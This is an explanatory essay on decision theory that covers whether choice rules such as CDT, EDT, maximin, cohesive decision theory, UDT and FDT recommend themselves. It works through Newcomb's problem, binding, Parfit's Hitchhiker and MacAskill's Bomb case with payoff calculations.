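| **Global Dominance** | another's lowest expected utility exceeds this option's highest |
| **Γ-Maximin** | another has a higher minimum expected utility |
| **Γ-Maxi** | another has a higher minimum or maximum expected utility and is no lower on the other |
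| **E-Admissibility** | every credence function in the set favours some alternative, though perhaps different ones |
| **Maximality** | every credence function in the set favours the same alternative |

In the 2023 paper, only midpoint expected utility always recommends itself, unsurprisingly, because it is expected utility theory with one particular credence. Pettigrew found that each of the other rules excludes itself for at least some ranges of credences, because midpoint expected utility does better by that rule's own measure. With three options and credences between 30% and 60%, Maximality ranks E-Admissibility above itself, and both rank midpoint expected utility higher still.

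Γ-Maximin fails most clearly, as an example in the published version shows. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A fair coin toss determines which of two choices you will face.

| | Red | Black | Yellow | Minimum expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First choice, option E** | £10 | £0 | £0 | £3.33 |
| **First choice, option F** | £1 | £11 | £1 | £1.00 |
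| **Second choice, option G** | £11 | £1 | £11 | £4.33 |
| **Second choice, option H** | £0 | £10 | £10 | £6.67 |

Γ-Maximin selects E in the first choice and H in the second. Before the coin toss, you are equally likely to face either choice, so whichever colour comes up, this strategy has an expected value of £5 and the strategy of choosing F and G has an expected value of £6. Γ-Maximin therefore rules out, before the toss, the only strategy that makes the selections it recommends in the individual choices.

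E-Admissibility and Maximality are harder to assess because they often permit several options. The 2023 results depend on the assumption that ties are broken in a way you can assign credences to, as if by a random device. Pettigrew and colleagues drop this assumption and consider each way of choosing among the permitted options. Someone who always maximizes expected utility relative to a single credence function from her set follows both rules, and under mild conditions both rules permit her strategy. The two rules therefore don't undermine themselves in the way Γ-Maximin does.

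However, E-Admissibility often forbids other strategies that follow its advice case by case. Suppose you will face one of two choices. In the first, you can take £10 for certain or gamble on getting £20 if it rains. In the second, you can take £10 for certain or gamble on getting £20 if it stays dry. Some of your credence functions make rain likely and others make it unlikely, so E-Admissibility permits either option in each case. But every one of them favours gambling in one case and taking the £10 in the other, so E-Admissibility rules out a strategy of taking the £10 in both, even though you will face only one of the choices. It also rules out choosing at random. Maximality gives similar results under stronger assumptions, including that you have exact credences about which problem you will face. Pettigrew and colleagues conclude that defenders of these rules must accept the value of coordinating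 choices across problems that may never arise, and they ask how this view differs from letting people pick an exact credence in the first place.

### Why maximin passes so easily

Maximin passes this test, unlike most of these rules. In Pettigrew's setting, one problem you might face is (0, b; 0, d), where both options yield 0 in the first state. If you face this problem and the first state is actual, you get 0 whichever criterion you use. Every criterion therefore has the same worst case, so maximin permits them all, including itself and a criterion that always chooses the option with the lower minimum.

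Two related rules pass for the same reason. Maximax selects the option with the best possible outcome. Every criterion has a best case of 1, since you might face a problem in which both options yield 1 in some state. Leonid Hurwicz's rule takes a weighted average of an option's best and worst outcomes, with a weight of λ on the best. Every criterion therefore scores λ × 1 + (1 − λ) × 0 = λ.

Maximin doesn't need this tie to pass. The first blog post proves a more general result for any finite set of problems. If some criterion R had a better worst case than maximin, then in the problem where maximin gets its lowest utility, R's choice would yield more than that utility in every state. Its worst outcome would therefore be better than that of maximin's choice, which is impossible because maximin always selects an option with the best worst outcome.

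Hurwicz's rule has no such general protection. In the lecture, Pettigrew claims only that it is "sometimes" self-recommending, and it fails to recommend itself in the following case. Let λ be one half, and suppose you may face either of two problems. In the first, you choose between a sure 4 and an option that pays 0 in one state and 10 in the other. Hurwicz's rule selects the risky option, which scores 5. In the second, your only option pays 5 or 10. Across both problems, following Hurwicz's rule has a worst case of 0 and a best case of 10, for a score of 5. A criterion that takes the sure 4 has a worst case of 4 and the same best case, for a score of 7. Hurwicz's rule passes Pettigrew's test because that test includes every problem with utilities between 0 and 1, which gives every criterion the same worst case and the same best case.

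Maximin also permits some weakly dominated options, which makes its success less impressive. In the choice (0, ½; 0, 1), both options have a worst case of 0, so maximin permits the first even though the second is just as good in one state and better in the other. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) notes that Hurwicz's rule has the same defect. Pettigrew repairs maximin with a variant, Maximin+, which also rules out any weakly dominated option.

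Maximin+ still recommends itself. No criterion has a better worst case, so Maximin+ could fail to recommend itself only if another criterion weakly dominated it, by doing at least as well in every problem and state and better in at least one. The other criterion's choice would then have to weakly dominate Maximin+'s choice in some problem, but Maximin+ never chooses a weakly dominated option.

This version is stricter, because it forbids criteria that select weakly dominated options. But it doesn't rank itself above expected utility theory. If you give both states some credence, expected utility theory never selects a weakly dominated option in these problems, and it has the same worst case as everything else. Maximin+ therefore permits you to adopt expected utility theory as well.

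Passing the test isn't enough to make a criterion correct. Maximin and maximax both pass, but given a choice between a sure payoff of 1 and a gamble that pays 0 or 3, maximin requires the sure payoff and maximax requires the gamble, so at most one of them can be right. Maximin passes even though it wrongly requires you to take a certain £1 over a gamble with a 99% chance of £10 trillion and a 1% chance of 99p.

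### The assumption that Newcomb's problem breaks

As Pettigrew acknowledges, his theorem doesn't settle whether EDT or CDT recommends itself. The proof uses the same credence p in the first state for every option. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, EDT uses a credence of 0.99 that the opaque box is full when it evaluates one-boxing and 0.01 when it evaluates two-boxing. Using a single credence for both would give CDT's expected utilities, so applying the theorem here would assume a way of evaluating options that evidentialists reject.

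The second step of the proof can also fail, because it requires that adopting a criterion give you no evidence about which problem you will face. If a predictor offered better problems to people who follow a particular criterion, the weights μ(D) would depend on your choice. Good's theorem about free information, which Pettigrew names as the inspiration for his approach, fails under EDT for a similar reason.

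Causalists are in a somewhat better position, since they hold their credences about the boxes fixed across options. The proof works for CDT if the agent will have the same credences when she acts as when she chooses a criterion, and if her choice of criterion affects neither the states nor the problem she will face. The Frustrater case violates the first condition, because leaning towards a box makes her more confident that it is empty. CDT's failure there is therefore compatible with the theorem, as is EDT's failure with transparent boxes.

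The published version keeps the restriction to independent states. On the forum LessWrong, the commenter SMK has suggested extending the test to theories about sequences of choices. One of these is sophisticated choice, in which you predict what you will later decide and plan around it. SMK suspects that sophisticated choice would undermine itself but thinks this may depend on how one interprets the theory.

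In his 2025 lecture, Pettigrew worries that every theory of rational choice may be self-undermining once states can depend on acts. If that is true, his direct argument would prove too much, because it would leave no correct theory for Newcomb's problem. The self-endorsement requirement would then have to apply only where your way of choosing doesn't affect the problems you face, as Pettigrew and colleagues tentatively suggest, and we could not use it to choose between EDT and CDT in the cases where they disagree.

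## Choosing a criterion before the prediction is made

In most of the tests so far, the choice of criterion came after the predictor had stocked the boxes. Suppose instead that you can adopt a criterion today, the predictor will examine you tomorrow and then stock the boxes, and you will act on that criterion when they arrive. Your choice of criterion can now affect what is in the opaque box, which is enough to make CDT recommend against adopting CDT.

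### The scores in advance

Once the prediction is made, your act cannot influence whether the box is full, so CDT can use "full" and "empty" as its states. It can't use them when you choose a criterion before the prediction, because the predictor will respond to the criterion you have adopted. But you can't influence how well the predictor reads people, so CDT can use "right" and "wrong" as its states before the prediction, though two-boxers reject those states afterwards.

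| | Predictor will read you correctly (99%) | Predictor will misread you (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Adopt one-boxing** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Keep CDT** | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

U(adopt one-boxing) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

U(keep CDT) = 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

These are the same figures EDT gave for the two acts, but here they measure the effects of choosing a criterion rather than how good the news of each act would be. A causal decision theorist would pay up to $979,000 to become a one-boxer before the examination, and nothing afterwards.

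EDT again ranks itself first. Maximin also ranks itself first if the predictor can err, because only two-boxing then guarantees any money. If the predictor cannot err, becoming a one-boxer today guarantees $1,000,000, so someone whose version of maximin would later make her take both boxes should replace it.

EDT also has trouble with advance choices. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) describes a case called Newcomb's Soda. Researchers give you one of two sodas at random. The "chocolate soda" produces an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the "vanilla soda" produces one for vanilla. You will receive $1,000,000 if you drank the chocolate soda, and $1,000 if you eat vanilla ice cream. Among earlier subjects, 90% of those who ate each flavor of ice cream had drunk the matching soda.

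After you drink, chocolate is worth $900,000 under EDT and vanilla $101,000. Before you drink, committing to a flavour is no evidence about which soda you will get, so under EDT a commitment to vanilla is worth $501,000 and one to chocolate $500,000. An EDT agent would therefore pay up to $1,000 to stop herself from following EDT later, whereas CDT recommends vanilla throughout. This assumes that the 90% figure applies to her. If she knew that by following EDT she would eat chocolate whichever soda she had drunk, eating it would be no evidence about the soda.

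### Son of CDT

Yudkowsky imagines a causal decision agent that can rewrite its own decision algorithm, as an AI system with access to its source code might. If it expects to face Newcomb's problem, it will prefer a patched algorithm that works like the old one but takes only the opaque box in that problem. He doesn't claim that the agent will choose this patch, since it may prefer some third algorithm.

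CDT's own reasoning shows roughly what the third algorithm would be. An agent that rewrites itself affects only what happens afterwards, so the relevant time is when the predictor collected its information. If the predictor scanned the agent on Monday and the agent rewrites itself on Tuesday, the new code can't change the scan, even if the predictor doesn't make its forecast until Wednesday.

| Predictor's information comes from | What a one-boxing rule does to the opaque box | What the successor does |
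|---|---|---|
| **Before the rewrite** | Nothing | Takes both boxes |
| **After the rewrite** | Makes it very likely to be full | Takes one box |
| **Both periods** | Raises the probability that it is full by d | Takes one box if d is more than 0.001 |

The last row follows from the prizes, because a one-boxing rule gains d × $1,000,000 and gives up $1,000.

Writers on the forum LessWrong call this successor "Son of CDT". It behaves similarly in a Prisoner's Dilemma against copies of itself. If the agent is copied after the rewrite, both copies will have the new rule, so CDT recommends installing a cooperative one. The rule can't affect a copy made before the rewrite, so the successor won't cooperate with that copy. The successor also has to keep to the plan that looked best at the time of the rewrite. If it went back to weighing only what its current choice could affect, it would take both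 boxes as soon as the predictor had left.

The successor therefore still takes both boxes when the predictor's information is old enough. Meacham describes a predictor who makes the prediction before the agent is born. No commitment she makes can affect what is in the box, so a causal decision theorist takes both boxes and gets $1,000. Schmied (2026), in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, thinks this limitation hardly matters for human beings, since nobody has been predicting people's earlier selves in enough detail.

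Critics find the cut-off date arbitrary. If correlations with a predictor matter when they arise after Tuesday, it seems odd to ignore the same correlations when they arose on Monday. A causalist can answer that the cut-off is Tuesday because the agent acted then, and that act could not affect anything on Monday.

### Theories that advise against their own use

Yudkowsky calls an algorithm "reflectively inconsistent" if it undermines itself, and CDT clearly undermines itself when its user expects to face Newcomb's problem. He mentions one exception, a causalist so proud of her way of thinking that no sum of money would persuade her to give it up. She endorses CDT only because she attaches enormous utility to using it.

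It is harder to say whether this inconsistency is a fault. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that a theory can be true even if it tells people not to believe or follow it. He called a theory "self-effacing" if it tells everyone to come to believe some other theory. To show that such a theory could be true, he imagined that Satan rules the universe. Satan can't change which theory of rationality is true, but he can make believing it have bad effects by that theory's own standard. The true theory would then tell people to believe a different one. Since Satan could do this to any theory, being self-effacing doesn't show that a theory is false.

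Parfit also described cases in which a person has good reason to become irrational for a while. In one, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, and the robber sees that threats no longer affect him. Taking the drug is rational, but what the man says and does under its influence is not. Causalists can likewise say that becoming a one-boxer before the examination is rational, even though it results in the irrational act of leaving the $1,000 behind. Pettigrew's argument that a correct criterion cannot forbid its own use conflicts with this view, unless it is limited to cases where a person's way of choosing doesn't affect the situation she faces.

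Yudkowsky accepts a version of Parfit's point. In his Alphabetical Box case, a superintelligence asks a mother to choose between box A, which holds $1,000, and box B, which holds $2,000. It will kill her daughter unless she picks the box that comes first in the alphabet, and picks it only for that reason. The superintelligence monitors her thoughts, so taking box A because she has worked out that it saves her daughter would not satisfy it. If she can rewrite her algorithm, she should replace expected utility maximization with alphabetical order for this one choice. Yudkowsky doesn't think this counts against maximizing expected utility.

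Yudkowsky does think Newcomb's problem counts against CDT, because the payoff depends on the choice itself. The superintelligence rewards a method of choosing, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to the choice it foresees, so everyone who makes the same choice is treated the same way, whatever algorithm led to it. He calls such problems decision-determined and says that an agent who foresees doing badly in one of them has no excuse.

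His other argument concerns the cost of commitment. Suppose a causal decision theorist pays $5,000 today for a device that will make her take one box. If the predictor foresees everyone's choices equally well, she will do no better than someone who simply takes one box without preparing, and she will be $5,000 poorer.

The causalist answers that the two women are doing different things. The first caused the predictor to fill the box, while the second found it already full or already empty and left $1,000 behind. Nor has the causalist's preference between outcomes changed, since she prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 both before and after the prediction. Yudkowsky replies that an evidentialist could make the same kind of excuse in Newcomb's Soda, where committing to vanilla beforehand and choosing it later differ in news value. He would reject both excuses, because in each case the person's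 outcome is the same no matter when she decides. But this assumes that decisions with the same outcome are the same decision, which a causalist has no reason to grant. Yudkowsky concedes that his argument only thinly conceals the original disagreement between one-boxers and two-boxers.

### Acting on a disposition you were right to acquire

The philosopher David Gauthier rejected the separation that Parfit relies on. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he compared two ways of approaching a Prisoner's Dilemma. A straightforward maximizer does whatever is best for her given what the others are doing, and so never cooperates. A constrained maximizer cooperates with people she expects to cooperate. If people can tell one another's dispositions well enough, constrained maximizers get benefits of cooperation that straightforward maximizers miss, so it is rational to become a constrained maximizer.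 Gauthier concluded that it is also rational to act as one, even when cheating would be advantageous.

On Gauthier's view, one-boxing is rational for someone who was right to acquire the disposition to one-box. CDT can recommend acquiring that disposition in advance, but it also implies that the later act is irrational, which Gauthier denies.

A useful disposition can require terrible acts. Suppose a country tries to deter an attack by sincerely intending to retaliate, and the attack comes anyway. Retaliation would now kill millions and protect nobody. In a 1984 essay on deterrence, Gauthier accepted that if it was rational to form the intention, it was rational to carry it out. He later drew back, proposing in *Assure and Threaten* (1994) that you should carry out a plan only if you expect to do better by carrying it out than if you had never adopted it. Keeping a promise that won you someone's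 help can pass this test, but carrying out a failed threat does not.

Taking one box would also pass the test. A person who adopted the plan before the examination expects $990,000 from carrying it out and would have expected $11,000 had she never adopted it. If the boxes were transparent and she saw that the large one was empty, the plan would fail the test, and she could take the $1,000. A causalist will say that the test makes the wrong comparison, because she can no longer choose never to have adopted the plan, and taking both boxes now yields $1,000 more than taking one.

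Others have tried to explain why a rational person would follow through. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, surveys arguments that it can be rational not to reconsider a plan, and arguments for first identifying a beneficial way of deliberating and then acting on it, even against your present preferences. Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, defend one-boxing on the ground that a rational person's intentions cohere over time, and compare this to the follow-through that an effective golf swing needs. Causalists can admit the value of such coherence but deny that it gives you a reason to leave the money once the box is full or empty.

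### Binding and deciding

In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz accepts for the sake of argument that an ideally rational agent who knew what was coming would bind herself to take one box. But he says she wouldn't decide to take one box when the boxes arrived, because she would have turned her later self into something like an automaton that carries out the plan without deliberating. On this view, a rational agent can end up taking one box, but she can't rationally decide to.

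This lets the causalist remove the apparent contradiction in her advice. CDT recommends binding yourself before the examination, and two-boxing if you are still free to choose after it. No one can follow both recommendations, because someone who has bound herself is no longer free to choose. Gauthier's constrained maximizer, by contrast, is supposed to still be choosing when she cooperates.

Schwarz then considers the suggestion, which he attributes to Spohn, that people should bind themselves to one-boxing even if they don't know that they will ever face Newcomb's problem. One might think that one-boxers do better in that problem and no worse anywhere else. Schwarz replies with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same, but a demon has put $1,000,000 in the opaque one if it found that you would take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem, and nothing if it found that you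 would take one. Everyone takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, since nothing rewards restraint there. If the demon and the predictor are both right 99% of the time, the two dispositions have these expected payoffs:

| Disposition in the original problem | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's Revenge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One-boxing** | $990,000 | $11,000 | $500,500 |
| **Two-boxing** | $11,000 | $991,000 | $501,000 |

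If you are equally likely to face either problem, two-boxing earns $500 more on average. Schwarz sees no reason to think Newcomb's problem is more likely than the other, so he thinks we can't say in general which disposition pays better.

A commenter on the post disagreed about the odds, arguing that people constantly judge others' character to decide whether to trust them, and reward those who won't take advantage, while demons who punish that trait are rare. Schwarz answered that real people also care about integrity, reputation and one another, so everyday cases of trust may not be Newcomb problems once we count everything that matters to them. Yudkowsky's test also separates the two cases, because in Newcomb's Revenge people who make the same choice get different amounts depending on what they would do in another problem. Schwarz expects this complaint of unfairness and rejects it because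 he thinks both predictors reward a disposition.

### The Binding Principle

Binding might also excuse a criterion for failing to recommend itself. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003, published in *Mind* in 2004) discusses six puzzles in which decisions involve infinities. In one, Satan's Apple, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one after another within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, and each piece is worth its share of that. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, a loss of 10.

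Taking any one piece makes Eve slightly better off whatever she does with the others, because a single piece never makes the difference between a finite and an infinite number. Under CDT she should therefore take every piece, and she ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. By CDT's own scoring, the rule of taking the first hundred pieces and then stopping is worth almost 1. CDT thus ranks another rule above itself even without a predictor. Adopting a criterion settles infinitely many choices at once, and choices that are each the best available can together produce a very bad outcome. EDT has the same problem if Eve regards her choices as evidentially independent. In *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, Bartha, Barker and Hájek compare her situation to having intransitive preferences, although no single preference of hers looks defective.

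If Eve could bind herself, she would commit to some large finite number of pieces and stay in Eden. In a passage that Meacham quotes, Arntzenius and his co-authors conclude that "certain situations exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind" and that this is not a defect in the agents. Wells attributes to them the general claim that a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. Meacham calls this claim the "Binding Principle", and they confirmed to him that it was their view.

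He distinguishes two meanings of "binding". The first is strength of will, so that the agent always carries out her plans. This wouldn't help a follower of CDT, because if she carried out a plan that CDT forbids, she would no longer be following CDT. The principle needs the second meaning, on which the agent has extra options, each leading directly to the outcome that some complete strategy would have produced.

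Meacham argues that with these extra options, EDT and CDT both recommend themselves in the cases where he had found that they did not. An EDT agent who faces the transparent boxes binds herself to one-boxing before she looks, and a CDT agent who is offered the apple binds herself to a finite number of pieces. The same reasoning extends to CDT's rejection of itself before the examination. If the agent can bind herself today, keeping CDT will lead her to do so, and by CDT's standard keeping it will then score $990,000, as high as adopting a one-boxing rule. By the Binding Principle, CDT's low score by its own standard when she can't bind herself would then be no objection to it.

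The principle would also excuse what happens in a case of Reed Richter's that Meacham retells. The man who is trying to avoid Death stands halfway between Damascus and Aleppo, an hour's walk from each. Night falls in five hours, and jackals will eat him if he is still outside. Whenever he takes a few steps towards one city, he becomes more confident that Death is waiting there and turns back. He wanders in the desert for four hours, tired and thirsty, before he has to walk to the nearer city. A man who could bind himself to a choice would pick a city at the start.

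Meacham rejects the principle. He compares it to a defence of CDT that appeals to random choice. If the man could pick a city by a coin toss that Death can't predict, his decision would no longer be unstable, but we still wouldn't know what he should do without a coin. Binding likewise puts the agent in a different decision problem, an objection Wells also makes. Meacham notes that knowing everything would get people out of trouble too, and that nobody thinks this excuses a theory that gives bad advice to people who don't know everything. Schwarz agrees that binding is analogous to randomizing, but he has argued that ideally rational agents need to be able to randomize, and he has some sympathy for the idea that they need to be able to bind themselves.

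The principle also has a technical problem, which Meacham credits to Elga. Consider a rule that maximizes expected utility for people who can bind themselves and minimizes it for everyone else. This rule gives absurd advice only to people who can't bind themselves, so under the principle as worded, that advice wouldn't count against it. Meacham suggests limiting the principle to rules that depend only on an agent's credences, utilities and available options.

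He thinks the principle gets its appeal from the weaker one that Wells accepts, on which a bad result is excusable only if no rule could avoid it without the agent binding herself. The weaker principle doesn't excuse EDT or CDT, because some rules do avoid these results, such as one that always tells the agent to act as she would have bound herself to act. Meacham counts it as a defect in EDT and CDT that they fail to recommend themselves, though he allows that one of the two theories could still be the best overall.

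### Criteria of rightness and procedures for machines

Many defenders of CDT would say that an agent's wish to be different has no bearing on which acts are rational. They distinguish a criterion of rightness, which states what makes a decision rational, from a decision procedure, a method for reaching decisions. In ethics, similarly, a utilitarian can hold that the right act is whichever produces the most happiness and still advise people not to calculate happiness before they act, because calculating takes time and makes others distrust them.

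Someone who accepts CDT as a criterion need not want to build a machine that follows it. Building a machine is itself an act, and under CDT, the builder should choose the design with the best effects. If predictors will examine the machine after she builds it, she should make it a one-boxer, as an evidentialist would. Schmied quotes MacAskill's complaint that functional decision theory is "not playing the same game" as EDT and CDT, because its supporters often ask which procedure works best. Schmied suggests separating the two questions. Decision theory would cover which choices are rational, and "commitment theory" would cover how to make your future self choose irrationally when that has better results. Schmied offers this mainly as a way to make one-boxers' practical advice acceptable to causalists, and doubts that it is the whole truth.

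Many researchers who favour one-boxing reject this division of labour. They say they too are asking what makes a decision good, and that the answer shouldn't depend on whether a brain or a computer makes the decision. In their view, CDT's advice to replace itself is evidence that it misdescribes good decision-making. A utilitarian who follows simple rules is still trying to do what utilitarianism recommends, but a causalist who rewrites herself has to stop doing what CDT recommends, even when she can apply it perfectly. They add that the cut-off date in Son of CDT makes it an awkward theory, and that someone prepared to adopt it might as well accept a simpler theory that always one-boxes.

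Defenders of CDT answer that a procedure can be ugly without casting doubt on the criterion that recommends it. They also appeal to the principle that it is never rational to do something you know will make things worse. One-boxing violates this principle once the box has been filled or left empty. Their opponents reply that following the principle as a general policy itself makes things worse, as CDT implies when applied before the examination. Neither reply settles the matter, because each side rejects the other's requirement by appealing to the one it finds more obvious. It may also be that no criterion can satisfy both requirements, much as no voting system satisfies every condition people would like it to.

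The choice of criterion would still affect how some machines are built. Suppose a predictor read a programmer's notes a year ago, used them to predict what her future machine would do, and set the contents of two boxes accordingly. A causalist programmer would design the machine to take both boxes, since her design cannot change what is already in them. An evidentialist who regards her choice of design as a sign of what the predictor found in her notes would design it to take only one.

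## Criteria that choose whole policies

Several criteria assess a whole plan of responses from a standpoint that later evidence doesn't change, and then require you to follow the plan they select. One is Meacham's rule that you should always act as you would have bound yourself to act. People who follow these criteria can take one box after the prediction is made without wishing that they followed a different criterion. However, the criteria sometimes recommend an act that you can see will turn out badly.

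### Cohesive decision theory

Meacham calls his version cohesive decision theory. It evaluates comprehensive strategies, which assign an act to every decision problem a person could face. The cohesive expected utility of a strategy S is

CoEU(S) = ic(w₁ : S) × iu(w₁) + ic(w₂ : S) × iu(w₂) + …

with one term for each way the world might be. Here ic stands for the person's initial credences and iu for her initial utilities. The colon marks the same blank as in Meacham's general formula for expected utility, so the theory has an evidential and a causal version. You should perform the act that the highest-scoring strategy assigns to the problem you now face.

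In Newcomb's problem, the evidential version gives the usual expected values of $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. The causal version recommends one-boxing only if the agent's strategy could have influenced the prediction. If the prediction was made before she was born, it recommends two-boxing.

Evidence still affects what people do under this rule, because a strategy can assign different acts to people with different credences. Someone who learns that it is raining will take an umbrella if the best strategy assigns that act to people who believe it is raining. Her evidence determines which part of the strategy applies to her, but it doesn't change how she ranks strategies.

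The rule therefore continues to endorse itself. Suppose a follower of the evidential version has seen the million in the transparent box, and someone offers to turn her into a follower of EDT so that she can take the extra $1,000. She declines because she still ranks strategies by her initial credences, on which one-boxing is evidence of a full box. She doesn't need willpower or an earlier resolution, and she can work out the best strategy for the first time while standing in front of the boxes.

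Which credences should count as initial is less clear. Meacham thinks using the first ones a person actually had would be arbitrary. He prefers the credences she ought to have with no evidence, or those an ideal person in her situation would have started with. He also offers a second version of the rule, which uses her current utilities and averages over her current opinions about what her initial credences might have been. Like EDT and CDT, this version depends only on her present state of mind and her options, as his definition of self-recommendation requires.

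Meacham admits that his rules have odd consequences. The evidential versions recommend one-boxing even when the agent can see into both boxes. The rules also recommend that the drinker go to the bar, even though she believes she will probably drink there.

### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) on LessWrong in 2009. It evaluates policies, each of which assigns an act to every observation you might make. Under UDT, you should follow the policy with the highest expected utility on your prior, meaning your credences before any of those observations.

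Abram Demski, who works on theories of this kind, explained updateless decision theory (UDT) in comments on MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). A decision problem for one person can be drawn as a tree of chance events and choices. UDT selects the complete plan with the highest expected payoff, calculated at the root of the tree. Game theorists usually also require the rest of the plan to be the best one from each later point, but UDT drops this requirement.

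MacAskill objected that judging choices by a prior ignores what you have learned. Suppose you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but you have now tasted both and prefer hummus. He argued that you should still choose avocado if you judge by your prior. Demski replied that the objection overlooks policies. If the prior probability that you prefer avocado was 70%, a policy of always choosing avocado gives you the sandwich you prefer 70% of the time, while a policy of choosing whichever you turn out to prefer gives you that sandwich every time.

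When your response to one observation affects what happens if you observe something else, the best policy can differ from the act that looks best on your current evidence. In an example from another commenter on MacAskill's post, a good predictor offers you a bet on a fair coin. You win $2 if you call it correctly and lose $1 if you don't. You can back out if you lose, but the predictor will pay your winnings only if it predicted that you would pay if you lost.

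You call heads and the coin lands tails. Paying now costs you $1 and gains you nothing. But if the predictor is reliable, the policy of paying has a prior expected value of 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50, while backing out has an expected value of zero. Under UDT, you should therefore pay.

### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, reach similar verdicts by different reasoning. They treat a person's way of deciding as a mathematical function that takes her beliefs, aims and observations as inputs and outputs an act. Under functional decision theory (FDT), she should ask, "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?"

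Yudkowsky and Soares compare people to calculators to explain how an output can matter in several places at once. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. When two physical systems compute the same function, they say that the behavior of both "subjunctively depends" on that function. A predictor with an accurate model of you is like the second calculator, because its forecast and your choice both depend on what your decision function outputs.

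In functional decision theory, causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator shows, her notes depend on its output both causally and subjunctively. Correlation alone does not establish subjunctive dependence. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, painting one green would leave the other pink.

The formal definition borrows Judea Pearl's "do" operator, which sets a variable to a value and recalculates only what depends on it. Let V be the value of the outcome, x what the agent has observed, P her credences, and G a diagram of what depends on what. The theories choose the act a that maximizes these expected values:

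CDT: E[V | do(act = a), observation = x]

FDT: E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

CDT changes the physical act and holds fixed everything the act doesn't cause, while FDT changes the output of the decision function and holds fixed everything that doesn't subjunctively depend on it. A CDT agent updates her credences on an observation x, but an FDT agent uses x to identify which output she is choosing. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a formulation of FDT that selects whole policies, though they say the difference doesn't matter for the cases in their paper.

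In Newcomb's problem, the opaque box is 99% likely to be full if we suppose that the agent's decision function yields one-boxing, and 1% likely if we suppose that it yields two-boxing. Under FDT, one-boxing is therefore worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. The agent still prefers one-boxing once she is sure she will take one box, and so is 99% sure that the million is there. Under CDT, she would hold that credence fixed and take the $1,000 as well. Under FDT, when she considers taking both boxes, she must suppose that her decision function yields two-boxing, in which case the predictor would probably have foreseen it and left the opaque box empty.

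EDT gives the same figures here, but FDT ignores correlations that don't come from a shared function. In the Smoking Lesion problem, a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also tends to cause fatal cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. A simple version of EDT recommends against smoking because smoking is a sign of the lesion. FDT permits smoking because the lesion doesn't compute anyone's decision. Yudkowsky and Soares think the case is badly confused, because if everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke and the correlation would disappear.

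They prefer a case in which a homeowner hears a rumor of termites that would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if exactly one of two things is true: she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and won't pay. If she gets the letter, paying would prove that she has no termites, so under EDT she should pay. Under FDT she should refuse, because her policy determines when the letter arrives but doesn't affect whether she has termites. A policy of paying would only cost her $1,000 whenever she has none.

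### Why there is nothing to bind

Before the predictor examines her, a causal decision theorist would pay for a device that makes her take one box, but an FDT agent wouldn't, because she will take one box anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT agents act as they would ideally have committed themselves to act, so they don't need to foresee the problem or spend anything preparing for it. For the same reason, they never pay to avoid information. If the boxes are transparent, an FDT agent leaves the $1,000 behind even after she sees the million in the other box.

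The timing of the prediction also makes no difference to an FDT agent's choice, because an accurate model of its decision function has the same output whenever the predictor built it. Son of CDT, by contrast, takes both boxes if the predictor's information predates the CDT agent's rewrite of itself.

Parfit's Hitchhiker, another of their cases, makes following such a policy look more sensible. You are dying in the desert, and a driver will take you to the city only if she believes your promise to pay her $1,000 on arrival. She judges such promises correctly 99% of the time, and dying would be as bad for you as losing $1,000,000. Once you are in the city, paying gains you nothing, so CDT and EDT both tell you not to pay. If you know this about yourself, you can't promise sincerely, and the driver will probably leave you behind. If she is equally accurate about people who will pay and people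 who won't, the expected losses are

Pay: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990

Don't pay: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = $990,000

FDT and UDT recommend paying. A causalist would have committed herself in the desert to paying if she could, but an FDT agent can truthfully tell the driver that she will pay.

The three theories reach these verdicts in different ways:

| Theory | What it evaluates | Standpoint | What it holds fixed |
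|---|---|---|---|
| **Cohesive decision theory** | A strategy for every possible decision problem | The agent's initial credences | In the causal version, whatever the strategy can't influence |
| **UDT** | A policy for every observation in the problem | The prior, before any of those observations | The chances in the prior, such as the predictor's accuracy |
| **FDT** | The output of the agent's decision function for a given input | Her model of the problem, not updated on the observation | Whatever doesn't subjunctively depend on that output |

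### Bomb

MacAskill devised a case to show what is wrong with this reasoning. You must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Taking Right costs you $100. Left contains a bomb, and if you take Left you will certainly burn slowly to death. A long-dead predictor simulated you to find out which box you would take, and she put a bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that you would take Right. She errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note telling you that she predicted you would take Right. You are the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor, so your choice can't affect your reputation or any later prediction.

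Under CDT and EDT, you should pay the $100. Under FDT, you should take Left, because if your decision function returned "Left", it would almost certainly have done so in the simulation too, and there would have been no bomb.

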